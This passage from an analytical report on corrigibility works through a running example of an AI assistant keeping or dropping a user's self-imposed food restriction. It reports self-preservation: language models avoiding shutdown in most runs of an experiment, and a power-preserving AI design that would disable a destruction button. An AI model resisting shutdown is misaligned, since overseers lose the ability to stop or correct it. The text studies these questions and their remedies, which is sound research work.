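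Thorstad objects that this reduces performance. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent gets 100, while one that chooses at random gets 50.5 on average. Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem. The loss may be acceptable if an AI would otherwise resist shutdown, but Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show that it would in the cases that matter most.

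The proposal concerns shutdown, but a similar idea could apply to menus. An assistant might prefer one dinner to another only when both are on the same menu. It would then have no reason to persuade Ana to put cake back on the menu, or to hide the button that removes it. But it would also have no reason to tell her that a dish she removed by accident was the only one her guest could eat.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, aims to avoid such losses by changing how an AI evaluates its actions. The AI predicts each action's reward as if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing anything, and it doesn't plan beyond that prediction. It therefore gains nothing by actually preventing a change. Hudson reports that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance, and that it led to the intended behaviour in grid worlds and in language models that received it as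 a prompt. The method makes an AI accept changes made through designated channels, so somebody still has to decide whether a late-night message from Ana counts as one.

An AI can comply with a restriction and still ask why. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent whose only aim is to stay under its principal's control. When ordered to kick a puppy, the agent asks for the reason before acting. Asking is easier with a restriction than with an order, because the AI can comply while it waits for the answer.

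Giving a reason may also improve compliance, though an AI should not need one before it keeps to a restriction. Thorstad reports an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply, and also when the instructions gave the reason for the shutdown.

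### When Ana asks for the cake back

At 11 o'clock on Tuesday night, Ana asks her assistant to put cake back on the list and order some. She may have new information, such as a friend arriving for a birthday. She may have changed her mind about cake. Or she may be feeling the temptation that she deleted cake from the list to avoid.

If she deleted cake because she disliked it or distrusted the assistant's choices, the assistant can do as she asks on Tuesday. Her Sunday and Tuesday instructions conflict only if she deleted cake because she feared temptation, and the assistant may not know whether that was her reason.

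One reason to follow her earlier instruction is that she was calmer when she gave it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises research showing that hunger changes how impatient people are. A restriction that the AI drops as soon as she asks would also give her little protection.

But Ana knows things on Tuesday that she didn't know on Sunday. Her earlier judgement may not have been better either, since people can already be tempted when they edit a list. An assistant that overrules her current wishes in favour of her earlier ones also has to decide which are her real wishes. If it wrongly decides that she is tempted, she will have trouble correcting it, because insisting will make her seem more tempted.

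*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what satisfying a person's preferences means when those preferences change or conflict, and suggests that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead. A good human assistant would probably remind Ana that she had taken cake off the list, and then order it if she still wanted it, unless she had said beforehand that the assistant should refuse. This seems the best default for an AI too, because merely deleting cake from the list is weak evidence that Ana wanted to stop herself from ordering it later, and an AI needs better grounds than that to refuse a clear request from the person it works for.

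### Delays and confirmations

Ana can avoid the problem by deciding on Sunday how the assistant should respond to late requests. Suppose, in an example made for this report, that she does fear temptation. Salad is again worth 4 to her, and cake is worth 1 on ordinary evenings and 10 on special ones. One evening in ten is special. She asks for cake on 90% of special evenings and 50% of ordinary ones, and she has salad whenever she doesn't get cake.

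If the assistant makes her wait an hour, she still wants the cake 95% of the time on special evenings but only 20% of the time on ordinary ones, because the craving has usually passed. If it asks her to confirm immediately, she says yes 95% of the time on either kind of evening.

| What the assistant does when Ana asks for cake | Average value of an evening |
|---|---|
| Orders it | 3.19 |
| Orders it if she confirms immediately | 3.23 |
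| Refuses | 4.00 |
| Orders it if she still wants it an hour later | 4.24 |

The delay works best because it separates the two kinds of evening, but waiting also makes her dinner worse. If it did so by more than 0.45, refusing would be better. If half of all evenings were special, even ordering the cake at once would be better than refusing.

Immediate confirmation hardly helps against temptation, but it works well against slips. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyse an AI that must do one of two things and commits to acting only after a human has given the same answer k times in a row. The human gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time, and a mismatch sends them back to the start. Each step of delay multiplies the value of getting the right result by γ, which is slightly below 1. The AI should choose the k that maximises

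γ^k × (1 − ε)^k ÷ (1 − γ^k × (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)).

The numerator is the discounted chance that all k answers are right, and the denominator accounts for starting again. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10%, the formula gives 0.891 for a single order, 0.964 for an order with one confirmation, and 0.958 with two. One confirmation is therefore best, and it reduces the chance that the AI does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. If people make more mistakes, more confirmations help at first, but eventually people fail to confirm so many correct orders that fewer confirmations are better.

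This calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, but a craving can last all evening. If Ana is tempted on 10% of evenings and gives the same answer every time the assistant asks, ten confirmations leave the error rate at 10%. The confirmations have to be far enough apart for the craving to pass. An office user who clicks "delete" by accident needs to be asked only once, right away.

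Heitzig and Potham's AI tries to preserve people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, instead of trying to learn what they want. It would make binding commitments about how it will respond, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Ana would benefit too, because if she knows about a delay on Sunday, she may mention the birthday earlier in the day.

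An AI that preserves options may undervalue commitment. Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by raising the chance of achieving each possible goal to an exponent, for which they suggest 2, then adding the results and taking the base-2 logarithm. Suppose Ana's only possible goals are to eat salad and to eat cake. When both are available, she can certainly get cake, but succeeds in eating salad only half the time. Her power is log₂(1 + 0.25), or 0.32. If she removes cake from her options, she can certainly eat salad but can't get cake, and her power falls to 0. By this measure she is worse off, though she may have removed cake precisely so that she would eat salad. Heitzig and Potham also find that their AI would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, so it would not keep to every restriction.

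A rule that Ana sets in advance also has limits. She can't foresee every special evening, and she may choose a delay that is too short, just as the bank customers in the Philippines chose penalties that were too small. A request to remove the delay should wait as long as a request for cake, because the delay won't protect Ana if she can switch it off at 11 o'clock on Tuesday night. A request to make the rule stricter can take effect at once, since she will have missed only a slice of cake if she regrets it in the morning.
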